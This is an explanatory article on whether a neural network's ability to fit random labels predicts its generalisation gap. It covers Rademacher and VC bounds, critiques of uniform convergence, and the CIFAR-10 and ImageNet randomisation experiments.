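# Does a neural network's capacity to fit random labels predict how well it generalises?

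## What it means for capacity to predict generalisation

The capacity of a neural network is how much data it can fit under a given training procedure. Generalisation is a trained network's ability to do as well on new data as on its training data. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, guarantees that low-capacity learners generalise well but gives no such guarantee for high-capacity ones. One way to measure capacity is to assign the labels in a dataset at random and see how many of them a network can learn to reproduce. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard image-recognition networks reproduce all or nearly all of them, although many of the same networks generalise well when trained on correct labels. Researchers have since disagreed about how much they can infer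 from random-label measurements about performance on real data.

### Classifiers, training and the gap

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this through layers of simple arithmetic, and its output depends on its parameters, which often number in the millions. Training starts with random parameter values and a training set of labelled inputs. In stochastic gradient descent, the network processes a small batch of examples, and a loss function gives a higher value when the network assigns the correct labels a lower probability. The training program then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, moves each one a small step in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes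 many.

The training error is the share of the training set that the finished network gets wrong. A low training error alone is little evidence that the network will do well on new examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer, and the other learns patterns that give the right answer nine times in ten. The memoriser does better if the exam repeats old questions but may struggle with new ones. Researchers therefore measure the test error on a test set, which is a set of examples held back from training.

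The generalisation gap of a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{gap}(f) = E_{\text{new}}(f) - E_{\text{train}}(f),$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the training error and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that $f$ mislabels a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute $E_{\text{new}}$ exactly, so the test error stands in for it. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cautions that this substitution can obscure noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and differences between the test data and the population of interest. The noise is easy to estimate. With 10,000 test images and a true error of 10%, chance alone typically shifts the measured error by about 0.3 percentage points. Vocabulary is a further trap: some papers write "generalization error" for the gap, and others use the same phrase for the error on new data.

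The gap and the test error can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A mislabels none of its training images and 10% of the test images, while network B mislabels 25% of its training images and 30% of the test images. B has the smaller gap, 5 points against 10, but three times the test error. An untrained network has a gap close to zero because it does about equally badly on both sets, as *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out. The gap and the test error give the same ranking when the training errors are equal. If a network has zero training error, its gap equals its test error, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) accordingly treats the gap as the one remaining worry once optimisation has made the training error small. A study that compares networks with unequal training errors, or that tries to predict test accuracy, is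 not directly a study of the gap.

### Random labels

A random label is assigned by chance, independently of the input. For a dataset with ten classes, the experimenter in effect rolls a ten-sided die for each training image, so one photograph of a frog may be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". The labels have to stay fixed throughout training, because a network could not memorise labels that changed at every epoch.

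A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, because each label is independent of the other labels and of what the image shows. A rule based on general features such as colour or shape would be right about one time in ten. To do better, the network must store information about individual images in its parameters. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats accuracy on random labels as a measure of memorisation.

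*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measures the information in $n$ random labels with $V$ possible values as $n \log_2 V$ bits. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that is about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, and no encoding can use fewer bits on average. Correct labels may need much less, since one rule can cover thousands of images.

A network that fits the dataset's real labels may have found patterns, memorised examples, or done some of each. If it fits random labels, it must have memorised them, and it will do no better than guessing on new images. With ten classes, the gap between its training and test accuracy is therefore about 90 percentage points.

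### Datasets and architectures

Most of the experiments use three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images. The ImageNet challenge set has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99% on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on ImageNet.

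Three network designs, or architectures, also recur. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. It receives a CIFAR image as a list of 3,072 numbers, and its design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it can detect the same local feature wherever it occurs. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and updates each piece with a weighted mixture of the others, where the weights depend on the content of the pieces. Transformers applied to images are called vision transformers.

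These designs have different inductive biases, the factors that lead a learner to one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. A CNN's bias suits photographs, whose meaning rarely depends on exactly where objects appear, while an MLP has no such bias built in.

### What one can measure on random data

The phrase "fits random labels" covers at least three measurements, and they need not agree.

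The most direct measure of capacity is the amount of random data a network can fit, called its random-label capacity. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on larger and larger samples and defines its effective model complexity (EMC) as the size of the largest sample it can fit perfectly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses random strings to measure capacity in bits. Both measures depend on the training procedure as well as the network, because an architecture can represent functions that gradient descent never reaches. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes an architecture's nominal capacity from the effective capacity that training achieves.

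How quickly a network fits random labels differs from how many it can fit. Two networks may both fit a randomly labelled dataset in full, one in 20 epochs and the other in 200. Song and Ye record the first epoch at which training accuracy on random labels reaches 99%. In their small transformers, this time depends mainly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset takes up, so larger models memorise the same data faster. Speed and capacity are closely related in that setting, but they need not be across different kinds of architecture.

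It is also unclear in advance whether fast memorisation of random labels should predict better or worse generalisation. It might be a sign that a network is prone to overfitting, or that it is easy to train on any labels. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels*, worked from the second possibility. They selected architectures by a proxy for how fast each converged on random labels, the angle between its weights before and after training, and found that the selected networks did well on real labels. Their goal was accuracy, however, so the result does not settle how speed relates to the generalisation gap.

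The surplus compares two capacities of the same network: how much more data it can fit with real labels than with random ones. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues express it as a percentage,

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{random}}}{C_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%.$$

The reasoning is that if a network can fit more samples with real labels than with random ones, the real labels must have some regularity that suits its inductive bias. A network that can fit many more should therefore have a small generalisation gap.

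Comparing a network's capacity on real labels with its capacity on random labels can reverse a prediction based on random-label capacity alone. For example, one network might fit 25,000 examples with random labels and 30,000 with real labels, while another fits 40,000 and 80,000. If more random-label capacity means a larger generalisation gap, the second network should generalise worse. But the second network fits 100% more examples with real labels than with random ones, compared with 20% more for the first, and by that measure it should generalise better.

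### What "predict" can mean

Capacity can predict the gap by bounding it from above. Such a bound is a theorem that, with high probability over the choice of training sample, the gap is no larger than some number calculated from the capacity. Learning theory uses Rademacher complexity in these bounds. It measures how well the best function in a class matches random plus-or-minus-one labels, on average. A correct bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing, if it only shows that the error is at most 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that low capacity guarantees a small gap, but high capacity only removes that guarantee, so a high-capacity network may still generalise well.

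A quantity that ranks networks need not give the size of any generalisation gap, but across a group of networks it should be larger where the gap is larger. Studies of ranking report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from +1 for a perfect rising line, through 0 for no linear relation, to −1 for a perfect falling one. Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order. It is the number of pairs of networks that the two quantities order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four networks make six pairs, so five agreements and one disagreement give (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

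A high correlation coefficient between a capacity measure and the generalisation gap does not explain the gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that changing a setting such as width or batch size can change both the measure and the gap, even if the two are not directly connected.

Capacity measurements can also help predict where behaviour changes as a model or dataset grows. One example is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) hypothesises that test error behaves irregularly when the EMC roughly equals the number of training samples, and that extra complexity lowers it when the EMC is well below or well above that number. Morris and colleagues place the corresponding change in language models at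 the point where the dataset exceeds the model's capacity in bits. These predictions can succeed where the other uses of capacity fail. If every network in a group has capacity to spare, a bound based on capacity may be vacuous for all of them, but the measurement still indicates how much data would fill each one.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that, of two networks trained on the same real data, the one that can fit more random labels will have the larger gap between test and training error. This could be false, because a method can memorise its training data and still generalise well. The nearest-neighbour method stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example, so it can fit any labels as long as no two inputs are identical. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*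 notes that, under mild conditions, this method still approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow.

The hypothesis compares networks, so a single high-capacity network with a small generalisation gap does not refute it. Two networks with equal random-label fit and very different gaps would be stronger evidence against it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues report such a pair on CIFAR-10, a CNN and an MLP that both fit the random labels completely. A defender could reasonably reply that 50,000 images may be too few to reach either network's capacity, and that a larger dataset might show a difference between them.

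That reply is harder to make if the network that fits more random data has the smaller gap, because the ranking is then wrong for that pair. If this happens regularly between architectures, the hypothesis fails as a general rule, even if it holds within each architecture. The comparison of CNNs and MLPs by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tests this, since the CNNs fit more random labels for a given number of parameters and also generalise better on images.

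If a network's capacity to memorise causes the generalisation gap, then suppressing that capacity while the network trains on real labels should shrink the gap. Becker and colleagues tried this and got opposite results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues caution against reading too much into such failures, because penalising a quantity may make optimisation harder or duplicate a restraint that gradient descent already imposes. In either case, the experiment gives little evidence about what causes the gap.

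There is a simpler objection to the wider hypothesis that capacity alone determines the generalisation gap. The same network, trained on the same images with the same procedure, can have a small gap on real labels and a gap of 90 points on random ones. Its capacity to fit random labels is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels, and only the surplus depends on the real labels.

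## Why learning theory expects random-label fit to bound the gap

A theorem supports the hypothesis that random-label fit predicts the generalisation gap. A model's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can represent as its parameters vary. If even the best function in the class matches random labels little better than chance, then with high probability no function in the class does much worse on new data than on the training data. The theorem holds for every source of data and every training method.

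### Rademacher complexity

Take a problem with two labels, written +1 and −1, and the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a training set. Set the real labels aside and toss a fair coin for each input, so that $x_i$ gets a random label $\sigma_i$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ on these inputs is

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

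Each product $\sigma_i f(x_i)$ is +1 where $f$ agrees with the coin and −1 where it disagrees. A function that matches a fraction $p$ of the random labels therefore scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The supremum picks out the best score in the class, and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ averages that best score over all the ways the coins can fall. If $a$ is the average best accuracy on random labels, then

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}) = 2a - 1.$$

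A class with a single function matches half of the coin tosses on average, so its complexity is 0. A class that can fit every labelling of the $n$ inputs has $a = 1$ and complexity 1. For a fixed class, complexity tends to fall as the sample grows, because matching ten coin tosses is much easier than matching ten thousand.

### The bound and a worked example

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, state a general theorem whose two-label case is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

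$$E_{\text{new}}(f) \le E_{\text{train}}(f) + \hat{R}(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The inequality holds simultaneously for all functions in the class, so it holds for whichever one the training procedure returns.

Suppose a class reaches 60% accuracy on random labels for 50,000 inputs, and take $\delta = 0.05$ for 95% confidence. The complexity is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$, and the sampling term is $3\sqrt{\ln 40 / 100{,}000}$, or about 0.018. The gap is therefore at most about 0.22, so a classifier from this class with 5% training error has a true error of at most about 27%.

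With 75% accuracy on random labels, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.52, so a classifier with no training errors could still be no better than a coin toss on new data if the two labels are equally common. With 100% accuracy the bound is 1.02, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

The formula $2a - 1$ applies to problems with two labels, but CIFAR-10 has ten. The general theorem replaces $f(x_i)$ with the error of $f$ on example $i$, which is 0 or 1, and doubles the resulting complexity. If a class can fit any labels, it contains a function that errs exactly on the examples where the coin shows +1, so its complexity is 1/2. Doubling this gives 1, which makes the bound vacuous again.

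### Why the bound holds

The proof has to bound the worst gap in the class, which is the largest value of $E_{\text{new}}(f) - E_{\text{train}}(f)$ over all $f$. The term $E_{\text{new}}$ depends on data that nobody has, so the proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of $n$ examples from the same source. The error of $f$ on this sample equals $E_{\text{new}}(f)$ on average, so the worst gap is, on average, no larger than the worst difference between a function's error on the second sample and its error on the training sample.

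Now pair the $i$-th training example with the $i$-th example of the second sample. Both came independently from the same source, so swapping them changes no probabilities. Toss a coin for each pair and swap the two examples if it lands tails. Write $\ell_i(f)$ for the error of $f$ on the $i$-th training example and $\ell'_i(f)$ for its error on the partner. A swap reverses the sign of the pair's contribution, so the quantity to control becomes

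$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\big(\ell'_i(f) - \ell_i(f)\big)\right] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i \ell_i(f)\right].$$

The inequality holds because maximising the whole sum over a single $f$ gives at most the total from maximising each half separately, and the two halves have the same distribution under the random signs.

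With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the error $\ell_i(f)$ equals $(1 - y_i f(x_i))/2$. The constant part averages to zero under the coin tosses $\sigma_i$. In the other part, $-\sigma_i y_i$ is also a fair coin toss, whatever the value of $y_i$. The factor 1/2 cancels the earlier factor of 2, leaving the Rademacher complexity. This term doesn't depend on the real labels, so it is the same for correctly labelled photographs as for the same photographs with meaningless labels.

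The results so far concern averages over possible training sets. To extend them to one training set, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can be from its average when no single example affects it much. Replacing one of the $n$ examples changes the worst gap by at most $1/n$. The factor 3 in the sampling term comes from applying the inequality once to the worst gap and once to the complexity, which is doubled in the bound.

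### VC dimension

An older measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold rule labels a number +1 if it is at most some threshold and −1 otherwise. There are infinitely many such rules, but the VC dimension of the class is 1, because no rule can label the smaller of two numbers −1 and the larger +1.

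The VC dimension measures whether a class of functions can fit every labelling of the most favourable inputs, while Rademacher complexity measures how well it fits random labellings of the inputs at hand. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) states that the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d_{\text{VC}}/n}$, where $d_{\text{VC}}$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the sample size. If the VC dimension is finite, the Rademacher complexity therefore goes to zero as the sample grows. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe as the fundamental result of statistical learning theory that a class has finite VC dimension exactly when it has uniform convergence. This means that, for large enough samples, training error is close to true error for all functions in the class simultaneously, whatever the data source.

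For neural networks, the samples would have to be enormous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that the VC dimension of a network with sigmoid units grows at least as fast as the square of its number of connections. They also give a cruder bound based on counting functions. A model with $d$ parameters, each stored in 64 bits, can represent at most $2^{64d}$ functions. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound drops below 1 only if the model has fewer than about 560 parameters.

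### Random labels as a penalty for choosing models

Rademacher averages had long been used in proofs like the one above. According to Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, Koltchinskii and the team of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi were the first to propose them as a measure of complexity. The measure was meant to help choose between models of different sizes fitted to the same data, since training error alone always favours the largest. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation makes this choice by adding a penalty for the complexity of each model's class to its training error and picking the model with the smallest sum.

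The usual penalties relied on the VC dimension. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, objected that these penalties have to hold for all data sources at once and are therefore often far too large for the source at hand. For some classes of neural networks the VC dimension is unknown, so an upper bound has to be used instead. Koltchinskii instead computed the penalty from the data by flipping signs at random, and showed that this amounts to minimising the training error on a randomly relabelled copy of the sample. Later work on neural networks took up his intuition that a reasonable class should separate correctly labelled examples, but "should not do this when the labels are randomly misplaced".

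Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2002) analysed a close relative of this penalty, the maximal discrepancy, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*. It is the largest amount by which any function's error on the first half of the training set exceeds its error on the second half. Flipping the labels in the first half turns every error there into a correct answer and every correct answer into an error, so the maximal discrepancy is $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on the half-flipped data. In terms of accuracy this is $2a - 1$ again, with half-flipped labels in place of random ones. A program that can train a classifier can therefore also compute the penalty.

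The following invented figures show how such a penalty decides between three models.

| Model class | Training error, real labels | Best accuracy, random labels | Penalty $2a-1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Large | 0.00 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The method picks the medium model. This is the original, practical form of the hypothesis, which uses random-label fit to estimate how far a model's training error understates its true error. The estimate is pessimistic by design, so the large model might still have the lowest true error.

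Koltchinskii noted that his penalty requires the exact minimum of the error on relabelled data, but in many cases a program finds only an approximate minimum of unknown quality. He suggested computing the penalty over only the functions that training visits. He thought the right measure might depend on those functions rather than on the whole class in cases such as boosting, which combines many simple rules into a highly complex classifier and often avoided the overfitting that people expected from its complexity.

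### Random labels as the worst case

Physicists had studied the same quantity for decades under another name. In their models of learning, the energy of a classifier is the number of training examples it gets wrong, and the ground-state energy is the lowest energy that any setting of the weights achieves. Abbara and colleagues showed that, for random labels, the two concepts are interchangeable. With $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, and $\alpha = n/d$, the ground-state energy per input dimension is

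$$e_{\text{gs}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(1 - R),$$

where $R$ is the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples. A class that fits all the random labels has zero ground-state energy and complexity 1.

This reading suggests why random-label fit should limit the gap. The worst case for a learner is data with no rule to learn. On such data with two labels, the true error is 1/2 whatever the learner does, so the gap is 1/2 minus the training error, or $R/2$. Real data contain a rule, so their gap should be smaller. Abbara and colleagues present this as a heuristic. The theorem's bound is $R$ rather than $R/2$ because it must also cover a function that fits the training labels and mislabels everything else. For a network that memorises two-label noise, the gap is 50 percentage points but the bound is 100.

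The connection also allows exact calculations, because physicists can compute the ground-state energies of simple models. One such model is the perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of an input's $d$ coordinates and outputs the sign. For Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, a perceptron can fit random labels on up to about $2d$ examples, a limit called the Gardner capacity. Its VC dimension is only $d$. With 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples, some labelling exists that the perceptron cannot reproduce, but it can almost certainly reproduce a labelling chosen by coin toss. Beyond the Gardner capacity, the Rademacher complexity declines, eventually in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the ratio of examples to dimensions.

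Abbara and colleagues compared this bound with the true error in a teacher–student model, where a "teacher" network with fixed weights labels the examples and a "student" network of the same design learns from them. The student can always fit the data, so its training error is zero and the bound on its true error equals the Rademacher complexity. For perceptrons, the bound is far above the student's true error throughout.

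In a committee machine, a two-layer network in which $K$ hidden units vote on the label, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{K\sqrt{\log K}/\alpha}$ when data are plentiful, while the true error shrinks in proportion to $K/\alpha$. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound but divides the true error by four. The machine can fit all random labels until $\alpha$ reaches the order of $K\sqrt{\log K}$, but the student's error starts to fall once $\alpha$ is well above $K$. Between those two points, the complexity is still 1 although the student is already learning the rule. This range widens very slowly with $K$, since $\sqrt{\log K}$ is only about 2.6 for a thousand hidden units.

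These models favour the learner in one respect, because the labels come from a network of exactly the same kind as the student. Abbara and colleagues therefore call this setup the best case. Photographs and their labels lie somewhere between a matching teacher and pure noise, and Rademacher complexity gives no information about where they lie.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem bounds the gap from above but not from below. Koltchinskii's paper includes a separate lower bound, but only on the largest difference between training error and true error anywhere in the class. On average, that difference is at least half the Rademacher penalty minus $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or about 0.25 for a class that fits every labelling of 50,000 inputs. High random-label fit therefore proves that the network could represent a badly overfitted function, but it is not evidence that gradient descent finds one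 when training on real labels.

The complexity also reflects nominal capacity, the best fit that any weights in the class can achieve, while experiments measure effective capacity, the fit that training reaches. If stochastic gradient descent fits 100% of random labels, then the class can too, and the bound is vacuous. If it fits only 60%, better weights may exist that it missed, so putting 60% into the formula does not give a guaranteed bound.

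A natural way to tighten the bound is to shrink the class of functions it covers. Training on real photographs never produces most of the functions that a large network can represent, so a bound that ignored them might be much smaller. After Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that standard networks fit random labels, many theorists tried this, usually by limiting the class to networks whose weights stay small or close to their starting values.

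### Limiting the class to what training finds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) gave two reasons to doubt the repair. They trained five-layer networks on training sets of different sizes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by more than half and makes the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is partly due to the training settings.

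Nagarajan and Kolter's second argument is a proof. They discard a small fraction $\delta$ of unlikely training sets and keep only the functions that the algorithm returns on the others. This is the smallest class that a uniform convergence bound could use, because any such bound must cover at least these functions on at least these training sets. They construct a learning problem in which every function in this class has a true error of at most some tiny $\epsilon$, yet the best uniform convergence bound is at least $1 - \epsilon$.

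The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and a very large number of random noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent sums the training examples, so the weights on the noise coordinates contain a trace of each example's noise. With the constants in this construction, the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score on every input, and a training example's own noise adds about 32 more. On a new input, the noise terms nearly cancel if there are far more noise coordinates than examples, so the classifier predicts the correct label from the signal.

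Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set gives a dataset on which each example scores about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small share of datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier, so it can't exclude the reversed partner of every training set. At least one remaining classifier is therefore almost perfect on new data but wrong on every example of a remaining dataset, and the bound must be large enough to cover that gap.

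A more realistic version uses a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were around 60,000, while its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points, which rarely affect new data.

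Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can lie from true error in either direction. Known techniques give two-sided bounds, and the failure extends to PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over many networks. The result would not apply to a truly one-sided method. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

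A network that can fit random labels and still generalises well does not contradict the equivalence between finite capacity and uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular source of data.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) replied that uniform convergence can still help bound the gap. They compare the trained predictor with a surrogate, a predictor that behaves similarly but comes from a class with uniform convergence. The trained predictor's gap equals the surrogate's gap plus the differences between the two in true error and in training error. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, but other arguments must control the differences. In one of their examples,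 a linear model has more features than examples and fits noisy data exactly. No class that contains the trained model with high probability has a small uniform bound. The surrogate is the same kind of model fitted to the data without the noise, and its class does have a small uniform bound. This surrogate cannot be trained in practice, but the proof only requires that it exist.

### Why no such bound is tight everywhere

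Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. When the size of the training set is at most half the VC dimension, no estimate of the true error that uses only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class can be accurate for every algorithm and every data source.

A function that fits the training set perfectly may be the true rule, with no error, or one of many rules that match the true rule on the training examples and differ elsewhere. Suppose the inputs come from a set that the class can label in every possible way, and the training set is half the size of that set. A randomly chosen rule of the second kind is then wrong on about a quarter of the inputs or more. The estimate is the same in both cases, so it must be off by about 1/8 or more in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that this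 happens for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and data source, unless the estimate fails on very simple algorithms.

Even if we know the algorithm, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every rule in a rich class when the algorithm learns some of those rules well. In one example with 11 labels, the algorithm either finds the true rule or is wrong on about 91% of inputs, and any estimate of its error is off by about 45 percentage points or more with a probability above 40%. For comparison, choosing between the two outcomes by coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

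Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that a bound can be useful without being tight everywhere, and that others may dispute which published bounds their theorems cover. They advise anyone proposing a bound for large networks to specify the data sources for which it is tight, or to make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the conflict. Random-label fit alone provides neither, because it is measured without the real labels.

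## Experiments that replace real labels with random ones

Large networks can represent functions that fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether training reaches such functions, and found that networks with ordinary settings fit random labels almost perfectly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it had been tempting to hope that natural images and stochastic gradient descent would together prevent this. If they had, the functions that training reaches would have formed a class of low capacity, and the classical bounds would have applied to it.

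### The randomisation test

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from statistics, the randomisation test, which compares a result on real data with the result on a copy in which chance has destroyed the relationship of interest. They trained each network on a real dataset and again on an altered copy, with the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Their experiments used six versions of the data:

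- **Real labels:** the original dataset.
- **Partly corrupted labels:** each label has a probability $p$ of giving way to a class drawn uniformly at random. The draw sometimes picks the original class, so on CIFAR-10 $p = 0.5$ makes about 45% of the labels wrong.
- **Random labels:** every label comes from a random draw.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one random rearrangement of the pixel positions applies to all training and test images. Neighbouring pixels no longer belong together, but the images still contain the same information.
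- **Random pixels:** each image has its own random rearrangement, which leaves little besides its overall mix of pixel values.
- **Gaussian:** random noise with the same mean and variance as the dataset replaces the images.

The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were two CNNs (small versions of Inception and AlexNet) and MLPs with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The smallest had 1.2 million parameters, about 24 for each training image. Most runs used no explicit regularisation.

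With random labels, the training loss took longer to start falling than with real labels, but then it fell quickly and the networks fitted the training set. Training took only a small constant factor longer overall. The loss started falling sooner on random pixels or Gaussian noise than on random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, so a network can more easily give them arbitrary labels.

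The networks also fitted every partly corrupted dataset perfectly. Their test error rose steadily with $p$ to 90%, the error of random guessing. At intermediate values of $p$, the networks therefore learned from the remaining correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

### The ceiling problem

The CIFAR-10 results without regularisation directly test whether a network's fit to random labels predicts how well it generalises. Every network in the table reached 100% training accuracy on real labels, so its generalisation gap equals its test error. One Inception variant lacks batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each batch.

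| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Gap on real labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 18.00 |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 50.51% | 49.49 |

Three of the networks all have the maximum random-label accuracy, but their generalisation gaps range from 14 to 48 points. Random-label accuracy therefore cannot rank these three by how well they generalise.

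The small remaining differences in random-label accuracy do not support the hypothesis. AlexNet failed to fit 90 of the 50,000 random labels, and the one-layer MLP failed to fit 330. Seven of the ten pairs of networks differ in random-label accuracy, and in six of these the network that fits fewer random labels has the larger generalisation gap. But such small shortfalls could easily come from when training stopped, so they are only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

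The ceiling was predictable from the size of the networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of what the smallest network in the table has. Their network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0).$$

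The vector $a$ projects each input to a single number, and a suitable $a$ gives every input a different number. Once the inputs are sorted by this number, the thresholds can be chosen so that $b_1$ lies below the first input, $b_2$ lies between the first and second, and so on. The first input then activates only the first unit, so $w_1$ can be set to give it the right output. The second input activates the first two units, and since $w_1$ is already fixed, $w_2$ can correct any remaining error. Repeating this for the remaining weights fits all $n$ labels.

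The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that gradient descent can find them. Comparing the capacities of networks this large requires either far more than 50,000 examples or a measure that still varies among networks that fit all the examples, such as training time.

### ImageNet and regularisation

ImageNet is a harder test of a network's capacity than CIFAR-10, because its random labels contain about 1.6 megabytes of information, compared with 21 kilobytes. A full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on them and 0.11% test accuracy, which is about chance. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for random labels and thought that doing so would probably make perfect training accuracy possible.

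They also compared training with and without weight decay, dropout (which switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each step) and data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of the images, such as random crops). Adding weight decay alone lowered Inception's training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%. On real labels, it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 39.7 to 23.4 points. The hypothesis predicts that these two measures will fall together, and accuracy on random labels was below 100% in both cases, so it could register a difference. However, this is a single comparison, and part of the gap narrowed because training accuracy on real labels fell from 99.53% to 90.60%. The rest came from a 7.4-point rise in test accuracy.

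With weight decay, Inception and the MLPs still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge on them. Without regularisation, AlexNet had fitted 99.82% of them. On real labels, weight decay reduced AlexNet's generalisation gap by only 1.3 percentage points, from 23.9 to 22.6.

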